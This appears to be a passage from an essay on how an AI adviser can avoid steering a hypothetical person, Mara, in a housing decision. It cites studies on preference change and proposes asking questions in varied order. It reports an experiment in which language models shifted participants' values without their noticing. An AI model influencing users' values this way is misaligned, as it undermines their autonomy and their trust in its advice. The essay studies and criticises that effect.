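Public health campaigns deliberately change what people want, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes how institutions justify this by pointing to the misinformation or addiction behind preferences such as smoking. This justification depends on the preference being distorted. Mara's adviser can't use it, because no fact settles whether her reluctance is a distortion.

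Staying silent about the options doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language models discussed dilemmas with participants but withheld recommendations and left the decisions to them. The participants' average value priorities still shifted in a common direction, toward personal concerns, and their favourable ratings of the conversations did not reveal it. The dilemmas were not the participants' own, so the effect on someone like Mara could be larger or smaller. The shift was temporary, but she could sign a contract of sale before it faded.

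*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes inappropriate adoption of an AI's values from two harmless kinds of influence. In values clarification, the AI helps someone articulate a value they already held. In genuine moral learning, the person reflects on the AI's view and feels that the new position authentically represents their values. The distinction makes sense for most conversations, but neither harmless category fits Mara easily. She has no settled value for the adviser to help her articulate. And if she could sincerely settle either way, she might feel that her new position was authentically hers whichever way the adviser led her.

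Some influence is unavoidable, so it is more realistic to require only that the adviser not choose questions to get a particular answer. The adviser could raise the mother and the roof in both orders, on different days, and tell Mara which outcome would be easier to arrange. If her answer changes with the order, she hasn't settled the question yet, and a short lease gives her more time. If her answer stays the same, the adviser has a reason to follow it that doesn't depend on confidence in either reading.
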